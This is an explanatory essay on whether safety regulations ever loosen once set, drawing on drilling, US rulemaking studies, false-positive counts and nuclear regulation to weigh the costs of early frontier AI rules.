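# Do safety regulations ever loosen once set, and what that means for early AI rules

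## The claim that safety rules only tighten, and how to test it

Safety regulations are legal rules that limit the harm done by products, workplaces and technologies. They may ban an activity, cap an exposure, or require a firm to prove something before it sells a product. Legislators now propose such rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, while experts still disagree about how large the risks are. Opponents often argue that safety rules in other industries have only ever tightened, so a mistaken early rule about AI would be permanent. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, makes a broader case for restraint. It estimates that hundreds of US federal proposals a year target particular technological threats, and argues that "however fast technology may move, the law must not chase it".

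A government that decides whether to regulate a risk before the evidence is clear can make two kinds of mistake. A regulatory false positive is a rule against a suspected risk that later evidence shows did not exist. A regulatory false negative is a real risk that went unregulated despite early warnings. Inquiries after disasters tend to find false negatives. *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret* (Bennear, 2017) cites two examples. The commission on Hurricane Katrina found that engineers had designed the levees for "standard" hurricanes, and the commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill found drilling rules and inspections too weak to prevent a spill of that size.

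The total cost of a false positive, meaning a needless rule, is roughly *c* × *T*, where *c* is its yearly cost to society and *T* is the number of years it stays in force. People who expect rules never to loosen assume *T* is very large, so they consider an early mistake about AI grave. If governments usually loosen a rule within a few years of evidence emerging against it, *T* is small and acting early costs less. But if governments loosen rules regardless of the evidence, sound early rules won't last either.

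### Hanson's ratchet and the first replies

A ratchet turns in only one direction. James DeLong applied the image to regulation in 1983, writing in *Repealing Rules* that for almost fifty years the debate had nearly always been about adding controls and rarely about removing them. The version people now quote most comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who published *Regulation Ratchet* on the blog Overcoming Bias in May 2010, while oil from Deepwater Horizon was still flowing into the Gulf of Mexico and politicians were calling for stricter drilling rules.

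Hanson starts from the premise that any activity people are allowed to carry on will occasionally produce a disaster. If the public wants stricter rules after each disaster but never sees a long spell without one as a reason to weaken them, the rules can only get stricter. Hanson wrote that anyone who thinks this way might as well impose the much stricter rules at once, since the process leads there anyway. By the same argument, anyone who cannot imagine a quiet spell long enough to justify weakening a rule in effect wants to outlaw the activity.

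Suppose disasters come at an average rate of *λ* a year, each one raises the strictness of the rules by *d*, and each quiet year lowers it by *r*. When disasters are rare, strictness changes by about *λd* − *r* a year on average. The ratchet is the special case in which *r* is zero. If *r* is any larger, the rules can tighten after every disaster and still be looser after a generation than they were at the start.

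Hanson narrowed the claim the same day, adding to the Overcoming Bias post that regulation does sometimes weaken and that other forces also affect it. The ratchet concerns only one factor, whether there has been a recent disaster. Opponents of early AI rules often make the much stronger claim that such rules are permanent.

The health-policy blog The Incidental Economist replied in *Does Regulation Always Tighten?* that the ratchet argument is logically sound but does not describe what actually happens. Special interests weaken rules, some administrations enforce them loosely, and technology changes until a fixed rule no longer covers what firms do. A second post, *The Regulation Ratchet, Revisited*, conceded that regulation may move more easily in one direction than the other, but maintained that it moves in both.

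Readers of another economist, Bryan Caplan, argued over the same point after he endorsed Hanson's argument at Econlib in 2010. Some cited the repeal of Glass-Steagall, the Depression-era law that separated deposit-taking banks from investment banks. Another replied that this was a single reduction amid a general growth of regulation. Both sides could be right, because one was looking at a single law and the other at the total amount of regulation. The Mercatus Center's *How Regulatory Overload Can Make Americans Less Safe* estimates how long it would take to read the whole US Code of Federal Regulations as a full-time job: slightly less than a year in 1970, three years and 177 days in 2016, and three years and 108 days by late 2018. These totals don't show whether a particular rule will be removed once it is shown to be mistaken, so testing that requires tracking individual rules over time.

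### Why rules might stick

The best-known explanation is that officials are blamed for accidents everyone can see, but seldom for benefits that never arrive. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page on a website critical of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that approves medicines for sale, describes how this works. A patient injured by an approved drug appears on television and Congress asks who approved it, while a patient who dies for lack of a drug still under review has usually never heard of it. The page quotes Henry Miller, who led the FDA team reviewing genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s. His team was ready to recommend approval after four months, at a time when the average review took more than two and a half years. A supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, because such a quick decision would look bad if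 anything went wrong. Pandolfi's *The Invisible Graveyard* quotes a former FDA commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, who could not find a single case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug.

These witnesses are mostly critics of the agency, and anecdotes cannot show how often such things happen, though the academic article *Drug Evaluations* describes the same bias. If blame keeps rules in place, they should rarely loosen in quiet years, and should loosen soonest where the people they harm know who they are and can organise. AIDS patients did both, and *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* cites them as the rare case in which officials faced criticism for withholding drugs.

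A second explanation is that some groups gain from a rule once it exists and so defend it. Lee (2019), in *The Regulatory Ratchet*, argues that the costs usually fall on a large, scattered public, each member of which loses too little to fight for repeal or even to learn the details. The beneficiaries are easier to organise, as are the lawyers and suppliers who make money from the rule. Regulated firms can be among them, since a company that has already paid to comply has reason to defend a rule that newer rivals cannot afford to meet. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulating on the Technological Margin* notes that producers of high-sulfur coal shaped US environmental standards to shut out cleaner coal. It adds that the economist Robert Crandall named the wider practice of sparing existing plants and burdening new ones "new source bias".

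If this account is right, established firms should oppose loosening, and small or new firms should ask for it. A recent dispute over offshore oil fits the first prediction. In 2024 the US government required producers to post larger bonds to cover the cost of dismantling their rigs, and some major producers backed the rule, according to *Interior proposes rolling back bonding requirements for offshore oil and gas* (Bikales, 2026). The Interior Department (2026) estimated that small businesses would have carried about $6 billion of the $6.9 billion burden. Support from large firms may slow a loosening, but here it did not stop the department from proposing to roll the rule back within two years of finalising it.

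Procedure is a third reason rules are hard to change. To amend a US federal rule, an agency must publish a proposal, take public comments, answer them, and defend the result in court. These steps slow both tightening and loosening, so they create friction rather than a ratchet. The Cato Institute's *Embracing Ossification* points out that opponents of regulation had long championed such hurdles, until the Trump administration took office in 2017 and they impeded its own repeals, many of which the courts rejected. If procedure is the obstacle, changes should take years, partial revisions should outnumber repeals, and officials in a hurry should turn to waivers and postponements. Hanson's later *Why Excess Regulation* (Overcoming Bias, June 2026) argues more broadly that governments adapt slowly and markets quickly, yet governments steer markets far more than markets steer governments. If so,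 the faster a technology changes, the worse its rules should fit.

The last mechanism applies most strongly to bans. If a regulator approves a harmful drug, patients fall ill, doctors complain, and the error comes to light, but if it blocks a good drug, nobody takes it and no data accumulate. Writers on medicines call these type I and type II errors, and *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* concludes that only type I errors correct themselves. A mistaken ban should thus outlast a mistaken limit, because a limit allows enough of the activity for people to learn from it. If evidence does overturn a ban, it should come from somewhere the ban did not reach, such as another country or a permitted experiment.

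Economists use the term path dependence for the general pattern in which early choices make some later choices easier and others harder. Lee traces an example through American health insurance. Wage caps during the Second World War led employers to compete for workers by offering insurance, and Congress left most of that insurance untaxed. The wage caps ended after the war, but the tax advantage remained, and Congress wrote it into the permanent tax code in 1954. Workers lost their employer's insurance when they left the job, which gave advocates of Medicare, the public scheme for older Americans, an argument for further intervention. The example concerns a tax advantage rather than a safety rule, but it shows how the side effects of a measure can survive its repeal. *In-House Regulators* disputes the common assumption that firms return to their old form once a rule is gone.

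Lock-in is the extreme form of path dependence, in which reversing a choice has become impractical. Someone who calls an early AI rule permanent is predicting lock-in. Evidence of path dependence alone does not show that a rule is locked in, because a rule that is hard to change can still change.

### Why rules might loosen

Lee's reasoning about scattered costs also applies in reverse, when a rule's costs fall on a few large companies and its benefits are spread across the public. The companies are then the organised side, and they can pay for lawyers and lobbyists every year, whereas public attention soon fades. We should therefore expect such rules to weaken, starting with the provisions that cost the companies most, whether or not anyone has learned anything new about the risk.

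Safety rules can also loosen as people forget the disasters that prompted them. *The Regulation Ratchet, Revisited* quotes a reader with long experience in the military and in medicine, who had watched the same sequence in both. After enough years without a disaster, people stop enforcing a rule, then replace it with a weaker one, and finally abolish it. The post applies this to Glass-Steagall, which Congress repealed in 1999 after decades without a banking collapse on the scale of the Depression. A commenter at Overcoming Bias objected that Glass-Steagall had not affected Lehman Brothers, Bear Stearns or most of the other firms at the centre of the 2008 crisis. That objection concerns whether the repeal did harm, so the repeal is still a counterexample to the claim that rules only tighten.

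However, when disasters are rare, a period without one is weak evidence for relaxing a rule. In an industry that has one disaster every fifty years on average, the chance of twenty years without one is about two in three. The rule itself may also have prevented disasters during that time. The reader in medicine gave a better reason for relaxing rules. Some techniques in that specialty had become much safer, so doctors dropped part of the monitoring that the old rules required.

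The remaining force is elections, since a new government can order agencies to reopen what the last one did. If this is the main cause of loosening, rule changes should follow elections, and the next government should often undo those changes. Finance, Hanson's other example in 2010, shows several of these forces together. That year Congress responded to the financial crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act, which set stricter standards for banks with more than $50 billion in assets. In 2018, about ten years after the crisis, Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, with some exceptions. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) notes that the Federal Reserve's policymakers also placed more of the burden of proof on bank supervisors. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve found in its own review that the bank's managers were at fault, and also that the easing had reduced standards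 and made supervision less assertive.

### Kinds of loosening

Loosening here means any change that lets regulated parties do more than the rule previously allowed, or prove less than it previously required. It takes several forms, which differ in how much they relax the rule and how easily a later government can reverse them.

- Repeal removes the rule, as Congress did with the core of Glass-Steagall.
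- A weaker limit keeps the rule but asks for less, for instance by permitting a higher dose or a later report.
- An exemption frees some firms or uses. The 2018 banking law worked in this way for most banks between the old threshold and the new one.
- A delay moves the date on which duties begin.
- Lax enforcement leaves the text alone while inspectors look less often or demand less.

Lax enforcement is the hardest of these to put a date on, since it may leave no trace in the law. Dropping a proposed requirement does not count as loosening. In March 2026 three US bank regulators discarded a 2023 plan for new capital requirements, as the R Street Institute recounts in *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026), but banks had never had to meet those requirements. A proposal to relax a rule does not count either until the agency finalises it.

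The cause of loosening matters as much as its form. Loosening is evidence-led when it happens because new data showed that the risk was smaller, or the rule less useful, than the rule's makers believed. It is political when lobbying or a change of government brought it about without such data. Only evidence-led loosening shows that a system corrects its false positives. Political loosening shows that rules can loosen, but it removes good rules as readily as bad ones. Many cases mix the two, and agencies nearly always cite science, so the stated reason is weak evidence of the actual cause. A better test is whether the data existed before the decision and came from someone with no stake in it.

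### Four questions for every case

Four questions, put to each rule in turn, allow a comparison across industries:

1. What changed?
2. Who produced the evidence?
3. Who pushed for the change?
4. How long did it take, both from the making of the rule and from the appearance of the evidence against it?

Hanson's drilling example is a convenient first test. In April 2016, six years after Deepwater Horizon, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the offshore safety regulator within the Interior Department, issued a rule on well control and on blowout preventers, the valve assemblies that seal a well in an emergency. This was the tightening Hanson had foreseen. The bureau loosened the rule in May 2019. The Interior Department's *BSEE Finalizes Improved Blowout Preventer and Well Control Regulations* (2019) reports that the bureau revised 68 of the 342 provisions, left 274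 unchanged and added 33. *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*, a timeline from Harvard's environmental law programme (EELP), cites reports that the bureau had already granted 1,700 waivers. The bureau tightened the rule again in August 2023, then proposed loosening it in February 2026. Under that proposal (Federal Register, 2026), operators would have 120 days instead of 90 to begin investigating a failed blowout preventer, and would have to submit their outside inspectors' qualifications only if the bureau asked. The proposal would save the whole industry an estimated $434,412 over ten years.

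The evidence is disputed. In 2019 the Interior Department compared its revisions with 424 recommendations from the inquiries into the disaster and found no conflict with any of them. Environmental groups sued, alleging that BSEE had disregarded the expert findings behind the original rule. In 2023 BSEE itself said its 2019 revision had "weakened certain safety provisions". For the 2026 proposal, it cites its experience with drilling operations and its routine contact with operators.

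It is much clearer who pushed for the changes. Donald Trump ordered the first review in April 2017, Joe Biden the second in January 2021 and Trump the third in January 2025, and each time the bureau revised the rule, or proposed to, in the direction the new president wanted. Other parts of the response to the spill have come under the same pressure. In July 2026 the Interior Department finished merging two offshore bureaus, which critics say reverses key reforms made after 2010 (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). In August it proposed, for the second time under Trump, to ease safety requirements for Arctic drilling (Anchondo, 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*).

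The drilling rule counts against the claim that safety rules only tighten, since regulators loosened it within three years. But it gives little reason to expect that evidence will correct an early mistake, because all three reviews began with a presidential order. The 2019 revision also kept most of the 2016 text, even though the administration had set out to cut it.

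## How often rules are revised, and how often they prove overcautious

The drilling rule shows that a safety rule can loosen, but anyone can find a single case to suit an argument. Counts that cover many rules are harder to cherry-pick. Some researchers have counted how often US agencies revise their rules. Others have taken a long list of rules and scares that critics called needless and checked how many were.

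### What happened to 183 rules

*Dynamic Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2017) tests whether an agency's work on a rule ends once it publishes the final text, as textbooks on US administrative law suggest. The study covers 183 rules, following whole programmes at three agencies: the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). For each original rule, it traces every later final rule that changed it, added to it or withdrew part of it, going back to the mid-1970s.

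| Programme | Original rules | Revised at least once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA limits on toxic air pollutants | 81 | 67 | 83% |
| EPA orders to test particular chemicals | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| OSHA workplace standards | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| FCC broadcasting rules | 41 | 23 | 56% |
| All four | 183 | 133 | 73% |

The broadcasting rules deal with matters such as low-power radio stations and have little to do with safety. Excluding them raises the share slightly, to 110 of 142, or 77%. Wagner and colleagues counted 462 revisions in all, about 2.5 for every original rule. Their figures for the separate programmes add up to 573, so the ratio is approximate, but revisions far outnumber original rules on either total. Agencies often began revising a rule before it took effect.

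Agencies do revise their rules, but it is harder to tell how much the rules changed, because a revision could be of any size. One OSHA revision replaced "of" with "or" in a table heading. OSHA also made 189 changes to a single rule over the years, and the notices announcing them ran to 361 pages. Only about a third of the revisions went through notice and comment, the full procedure of public proposal and reply. That share is a rough guide to how many were substantial, though agencies sometimes made important changes without the full procedure.

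To find out what prompted each revision, the researchers read the agency's explanation. Agencies most often gave reasons of their own, such as a run of accidents on building sites. Pressure from interest groups came next, more often through letters and informal talks than through formal petitions. In the chemical-testing programme, nearly three-quarters of the revisions recorded deals the EPA had negotiated with manufacturers. These rankings leave out the air-pollution rules, the largest of the four sets. They also depend on what agencies chose to disclose, and an agency has little reason to report that a senator pressured it.

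Wagner and colleagues looked for a jump in OSHA's revisions in the two years after each change of president and found none. The drilling rule, by contrast, changed direction with each new president. The OSHA test was weak, though, because it covered only revisions that went through notice and comment, and OSHA made no more than a handful of those in any year. It also measured only the number of revisions, and a new president could change their direction without changing their number.

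### Did the revisions loosen the rules?

The study did not code whether each revision made a rule stricter or laxer, so the 73% figure cannot settle the argument about the ratchet. A rule would count as heavily revised whether an agency had tightened it five times or relaxed it five times.

Stays, which suspend a requirement, made up 22% of OSHA's revisions, so at least that share loosened something, if only for a while. The researchers also wrote detailed histories of a dozen or so rules, which include both loosening and tightening.

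The clearest example of loosening was the EPA's rule on halogenated solvents, which factories use to clean metal parts. Over about a decade the agency repeatedly postponed the date by which smaller users needed permits, and in 1999 it exempted a whole group of them without asking for public comment. Wagner and colleagues concluded that the changes, individually and together, tended to favour industry. They call this "policy erosion", in which no single step was large enough to attract attention.

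OSHA's "corrections" sometimes made rules stricter. The agency changed "should" to "shall" in a rule on concrete construction, which turned advice about one building method into a legal duty. It also made what it called a technical change to its asbestos standard, withdrawing permission to use disposable respirators.

OSHA loosened its standard for formaldehyde, a chemical that causes cancer, while under pressure to tighten it. Between December 1988 and August 1991, it suspended seven times the requirement to warn workers about the chemical. Labour groups challenged the standard in court, and the judges found that OSHA had not properly explained why exposures below one part per million posed no significant risk. Unions spoke for the workers in this case, but manufacturers in the chemical-testing programme faced hardly any organised opposition. When the EPA changed that programme's requirements,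 it often printed only the new wording, without explaining the change or showing what the old wording had been.

This pattern roughly fits Lee's argument about organised interests. Firms that find a rule too costly will tell the agency, whereas the people a rule protects may not know that it has changed. Wagner and colleagues suggest that an agency able to adjust a rule quickly can reasonably start with a strict one, since firms will report whatever doesn't work. That is a fair argument for early rules, but it depends on firms reporting honestly, and the agency would get no similar warning that a rule is too weak.

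### The claim that rulemaking has ossified

Scholars of administrative law have argued the opposite since the early 1990s. They say rulemaking has "ossified" because courts, Congress and White House reviewers have added so many demands for analysis that agencies struggle to make new rules or change old ones. Thomas McGarity, who later co-wrote *Dynamic Rulemaking*, set out the thesis in 1992, and Richard Pierce proposed remedies in 1995. If the thesis were entirely right, mistaken rules would stay in force however strong the evidence against them, including rules that were too lax.

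Jason and Susan Yackee tested the ossification thesis in 2012 by examining how many federal rules agencies issued between 1950 and 1990 and how fast. According to Wagner and colleagues, the Yackees questioned the strength of the evidence for it. The frequency of revisions is also evidence against it. In a 2017 review of *Dynamic Rulemaking* for Jotwell, Christopher Walker called the implications for theories of ossification "obvious and important", but stressed that the study covers only four programmes. None of them involves nuclear regulation, and Wagner and colleagues say their results may not extend to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

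Agencies can revise rules so often partly because they often skip advance notice and comment, which is slow. US law allows this for "good cause", for instance when a change is too minor to interest the public. About two-thirds of the revisions in the study skipped notice and comment, compared with roughly half or fewer of federal rules of all kinds in other research. Small changes are therefore quick, but large ones still face the analysis, comments and lawsuits that the ossification thesis describes.

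Repealing a needless rule is a large change, and Wagner and colleagues expect that piecemeal revision will rarely lead an agency to reconsider a rule from the ground up, especially once an industry has built its practices around it. The cost of a false positive is *c* × *T*, the rule's yearly cost times its lifetime. Ordinary revision mostly reduces *c*, as the agency grants exemptions and extends deadlines, and seldom shortens *T*.

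### Reviews ordered by presidents

Retrospective review, a regulator's re-examination of rules already in force, is supposed to make it possible to end a rule. Every US president since Jimmy Carter has ordered some version of it. In January 2011, Barack Obama ordered agencies to find rules that were outdated, ineffective or too burdensome, and to "modify, streamline, expand, or repeal" them.

In *Learning from Experience*, Aldy (2014) assessed the results for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on procedure. Agencies planned more than 650 reviews. Within two years of finalising their plans, they had completed more than a third, and over 90% of the completed reviews led to an amendment of the Code of Federal Regulations. That high share may reflect how agencies chose which rules to review, since they had every reason to start with ones they already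 meant to amend.

Aldy found that, of 37 actions that eight departments and agencies had listed as reviews, 25 had produced a final rule by September 2014, and only 14 of those rules mentioned the review. Some of this work had probably been under way before the president's order. Similarly, formal reviews prompted fewer than 1% of revisions in the programmes that Wagner and colleagues studied.

How many of the amendments reduced protection, and how many only reduced paperwork? The closest thing to an answer is a breakdown by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which Aldy reports. It covers nearly 250 completed actions, some of which served several purposes:

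- more than 100 made a rule more effective
- nearly 100 reduced the burden of a rule
- about 90 made a rule clearer
- more than 40 responded to a change in the law

If every action that reduced a burden also reduced protection, the share that reduced protection would be about two in five. The real share is probably much lower, because the White House had told agencies to prioritize cutting costs and paperwork, and much of the saving Aldy describes came from simpler forms and labels. The Department of Health and Human Services expected to save more than $5 billion over five years by simplifying reports and removing burdensome obligations for hospitals and other health providers. A proposal to simplify truck drivers' reports was expected to save about $1.7 billion a year. The Department of Labor, which includes OSHA, expected to save manufacturers $2.5 billion over five years by aligning US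 labels for hazardous chemicals with an international standard.

Removing a reporting requirement counts as loosening in the sense used here if a firm then has to prove less. But the loosening is mild, and it usually doesn't show whether the original risk was real. The EPA came closer to correcting a false positive in 2011, when it exempted dairy farms' milk containers from its spill-prevention rule. It had recognised that the Department of Agriculture already supervised the containers, so its own rule added little. The EPA estimated that the exemption would save about $150 million a year, a figure that the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese doubted.

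The reviews provide little evidence that agencies systematically test old rules against new data. Aldy found that the great majority of progress reports contained no formal analysis of what a rule had cost or achieved. Among 49 of the most expensive new rules, drawn from two annual reports to Congress, five resulted from a review and none included a plan for a future review.

Wagner and colleagues doubt that more such reviews would help regulated firms, which already get many of the changes they ask for. They would rather have reviewers examine rules that agencies have quietly weakened. But Walker, writing in Jotwell, argues from the same data that agencies need formal review even more if interest groups distort informal revision.

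### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

None of these counts measures how many rules were unnecessary from the start. The best-known attempt to find out began with critics of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act on early warnings of serious harm before the proof is complete. The critics said it would produce many regulatory false positives. When the European Environment Agency prepared a report on neglected early warnings in 2001, the report's editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of false positives, but received none they considered suitable.

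For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 alleged cases of overcautious regulation. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewed experts in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a few books critical of regulation. Two of the three researchers returned to the same cases for a later volume from the European agency.

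That later version, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), sets two conditions for a regulatory false positive. A regulator must have suspected a risk and taken measures against it, which excludes mere warnings and decisions to do more research. Later evidence must also show, with at least "high confidence", that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. Hansen and Tickner borrowed the phrase from climate scientists, who use it to mean 67% to 95% confidence. For each case they looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO), then for national reviews, and finally for individual studies. They sorted the 88 cases as follows.

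| Category | What it means | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | There was a hazard, and people or nature were exposed to it | Acid rain | 28 |
| "The jury is still out" | The hazard or exposure is uncertain, or experts dispute the evidence | Mobile phones | 32 |
| Unregulated alarm | People raised an alarm, but no regulator acted | MMR vaccine and autism | 11 |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics considered one harm and overlooked others | Hair dyes and certain cancers | 7 |
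| Risk-risk trade-off | Action against one risk could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat | 6 |
| False positive | Regulators acted, and the risk was not there | Saccharin | 4 |

The four false positives were all American. In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected Southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease, to badly damage the harvest again. In 1977 the government required labels warning that the sweetener saccharin might cause cancer. The FDA, which oversees food as well as medicines, was slow to permit food irradiation, which kills germs with radiation.

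Two of these four, the flu and corn programmes, are not safety rules in the usual sense, because they paid for preparations against a threat and did not restrict a product or technology. They also ended almost automatically, after a single season showed that the threat had not materialised. Only the saccharin and food irradiation rules resemble the kind that people fear will be permanent.

Food irradiation is a good example of a regulator loosening rules in response to evidence. The FDA had withdrawn its permission for irradiated canned bacon after studies found ill effects in animals. In 1981 the WHO reviewed the research and concluded that food irradiated below a set dose was safe. The FDA then reviewed more than 400 animal studies on its own initiative, found only five sound enough to support safety by themselves, and in 1983 allowed irradiation of spices and seasonings. It later added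 fruit, vegetables, pork, poultry, red meat and eggs. The first relaxation came two years after the WHO's review, although Hansen and Tickner note that experts had broadly agreed the technology was safe for some time before that.

A false positive can still be a reasonable decision. The flu programme had a budget of $135 million, and health officials knew that the epidemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If a new epidemic would have cost as much as the 1968 one, and vaccination would have prevented half the damage, the programme was worth its budget as long as the chance of an epidemic was above about 7%. This calculation leaves out the vaccine's side effects, which killed some people, but it shows why the officials acted.

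### One in twenty-two, or one in eight?

Four false positives in 88 cases is one in 22, and Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is "misplaced". But the rate depends heavily on which cases are counted. The 32 unresolved cases cannot yet count for either side. The 11 alarms that regulators ignored could never have been regulatory false positives, since there was no regulation. The fairest rate counts only cases in which the evidence has settled whether the suspected risk existed. There were 28 real risks and four false positives, so that rate is one in eight.

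Even that figure could change a lot as evidence comes in. If all 32 unresolved risks proved real, the rate would fall to four in 64, or one in 16. If all of them proved imaginary, and regulators had acted on every one, it would rise to 36 in 64, or more than half. The count is therefore compatible with false positives being either rare or common.

The settled cases are also open to dispute. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) welcomed the attempt to measure the problem but argued that the original study used questionable criteria for calling a risk "real". Cox wrote that the researchers sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements, and sometimes took a claimed statistical association between a substance and a disease as proof that one caused the other. Cox also objected that they counted a company's contamination of its own product as evidence of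 a real risk, which seems to fit the case of benzene in Perrier water. Under such criteria, a risk that does not exist can be counted as real, which would explain why the researchers found so few false positives.

The objection is reasonable because Hansen and Tickner held the two verdicts to different standards. They called a case a false positive only if they had high confidence that there was no harm, but they called a risk real if there was a hazard and some exposure to it, with no stated level of confidence. Proof of harmlessness is also very rare. They point out that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category for probable non-carcinogens. The choice of standards could change the result a lot. If only seven of the 28 real risks belonged among the false positives, the false-positive rate would rise from one in eight to one in three.

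Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that sorting the cases involved judgement and that other researchers might get a different number, but they maintain that most of the alleged false positives would still fail the test. The evidence supports that narrower claim, since the critics' list included the thinning of the ozone layer, asbestos in schools and second-hand smoke as a cause of lung cancer, along with 11 cases in which nobody had regulated anything.

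### What a list of accused rules cannot show

The 88 cases are ones that critics called false positives, so they are a poor guide to rules in general. Critics look for the most embarrassing examples, which should make false positives more common on the list than in a random sample of rules. But critics can only cite rules that someone has noticed. The list probably omits restrictions that stopped a useful product before anyone knew its value, as well as needless rules too dull to attract attention. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either.

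Hansen and Tickner's claim that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives has the same problem. The European agency's 2001 report contained only false negatives because its editors asked industry for false positives and received no suitable examples. Comparing those cases with a list drawn from critics of regulation gives little evidence of which mistake governments make more often.

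The study's definition of a false positive also makes it a poor test of the ratchet, because regulators as well as scientists must generally accept that the risk does not exist. This excludes any rule that a regulator still wrongly defends, however strong the case against it. It is therefore unsurprising that governments eventually abandoned or relaxed all four measures that qualified. The list can show that governments sometimes correct false positives, but it could not have revealed a permanent one.

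Finally, a rule counts as a false positive only if the risk it addressed did not exist, while many critics of regulation complain that a rule is too strict for the size of the risk. A federal assessment in 1996 found no known harm from acid rain to most forests. But acid rain had damaged sensitive ones, mainly high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States, so the controls on it do not count as a false positive. The count of 88 cases does not address whether those controls were worth their cost.

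## Nuclear power: reactor requirements and the rule on radiation dose

Wagner and colleagues left nuclear power out of their count of revisions, but people who believe that safety rules only tighten often cite it as their main example. The physicist Bernard Cohen complained of "regulatory ratcheting" in *The Nuclear Energy Option* in 1990, twenty years before Hanson's post. This section covers the rules on how companies design, build and run reactors, and the rules limiting the radiation that workers and neighbours may receive. In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, proposed to relax the radiation rules.

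### How reactor requirements grew

American utilities ordered dozens of reactors in the late 1960s, most of them much larger than any then running. Regulators were still writing requirements during construction, so some builders had to redo finished work. In 1971 a federal court told the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, to carry out full environmental reviews. The agency set new criteria for emergency cooling in 1973. In 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and the NRC eventually responded with detailed fire rules.

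On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The NRC issued no new operating licences for many months, then ordered changes to control rooms, operator training and emergency planning. Requirements tightened after the accident, as Hanson's argument predicts, but they had also been tightening for most of the previous decade.

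How much regulation added to the cost of a nuclear plant is disputed. Cohen cited an estimate that, between the early and late 1970s, new requirements increased the steel needed for a plant of a given output by 41%, the concrete by 27%, the piping by 50% and the electrical cable by 36%. Construction time grew from about seven years in 1971 to twelve in 1980, which Cohen thought had roughly doubled the final cost. The price of the work itself had also doubled after adjusting for inflation. Cohen multiplied the two increases and concluded that regulation had quadrupled the cost of a plant.

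That calculation attributes the whole increase to regulation. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) instead compares the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries by the date construction began. It uses "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if each reactor had been built in a single night. Among American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and completed before the accident, costs rose by about 23% a year. Among those still under construction when the accident happened, costs rose by 5% to 10% a year, though from a much higher starting point. In South Korea, costs fell over several decades.

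Koomey, Hultman and Grubler replied in 2017 that overnight costs hide the cost of delay, and that early demonstration plants distort the trend. The first objection matters a great deal here because if new rules add five years to construction, much of the added cost is five more years of interest, which overnight costs exclude. The figures still show that costs were climbing quickly before Three Mile Island, so the accident cannot have started the increase.

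In a 2020 paper, *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to separate the causes of rising construction costs by dividing the cost of a plant into components and modelling what had changed in each. "Soft" factors outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising labour, accounted for more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the increase. At recent plants, labour productivity was up to thirteen times lower than the industry had expected.

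These results rule out Cohen's assumption that regulation caused the entire cost increase, but they don't show exactly how much of it regulation did cause. Supervision costs rise when inspectors demand more records or a new requirement forces engineers to redraw plans on site, but they also rise when a project is poorly managed. Reactor requirements certainly grew and made plants more expensive, but nobody has shown that they account for most of the increase.

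### Relief for existing reactors

The NRC has also limited its own power to add requirements. Its backfit rule, which it strengthened in 1985, requires it to show that a new requirement for an already licensed plant would substantially increase safety, and that the increase justifies the cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, challenged the rule in court. In 1987 the judges struck it down because it seemed to let the agency weigh costs even when setting the minimum level of safety. The NRC reissued the rule in 1988 with an exception for measures needed for "adequate protection", and the court upheld that version the next year.

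The backfit rule makes it harder for regulators to demand more of existing plants, because alarm alone is no longer enough to justify a new requirement. It doesn't relax any existing requirement, so it isn't loosening in the sense used here. It also gives existing plants an advantage over new ones, the "new source bias" that Crandall described.

The NRC's hydrogen rules are a clearer case of loosening. When a reactor loses its cooling water, hot metal reacts with steam and releases hydrogen, which can burn or explode. The NRC required many plants to have recombiners, devices that turn hydrogen and oxygen back into water. In the Three Mile Island accident, hydrogen burned inside the containment building, but the building held. The accident prompted years of research into core melting, which showed that recombiners work far too slowly to cope with the hydrogen from a melting core, and that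 the smaller release they could handle posed little threat to the building.

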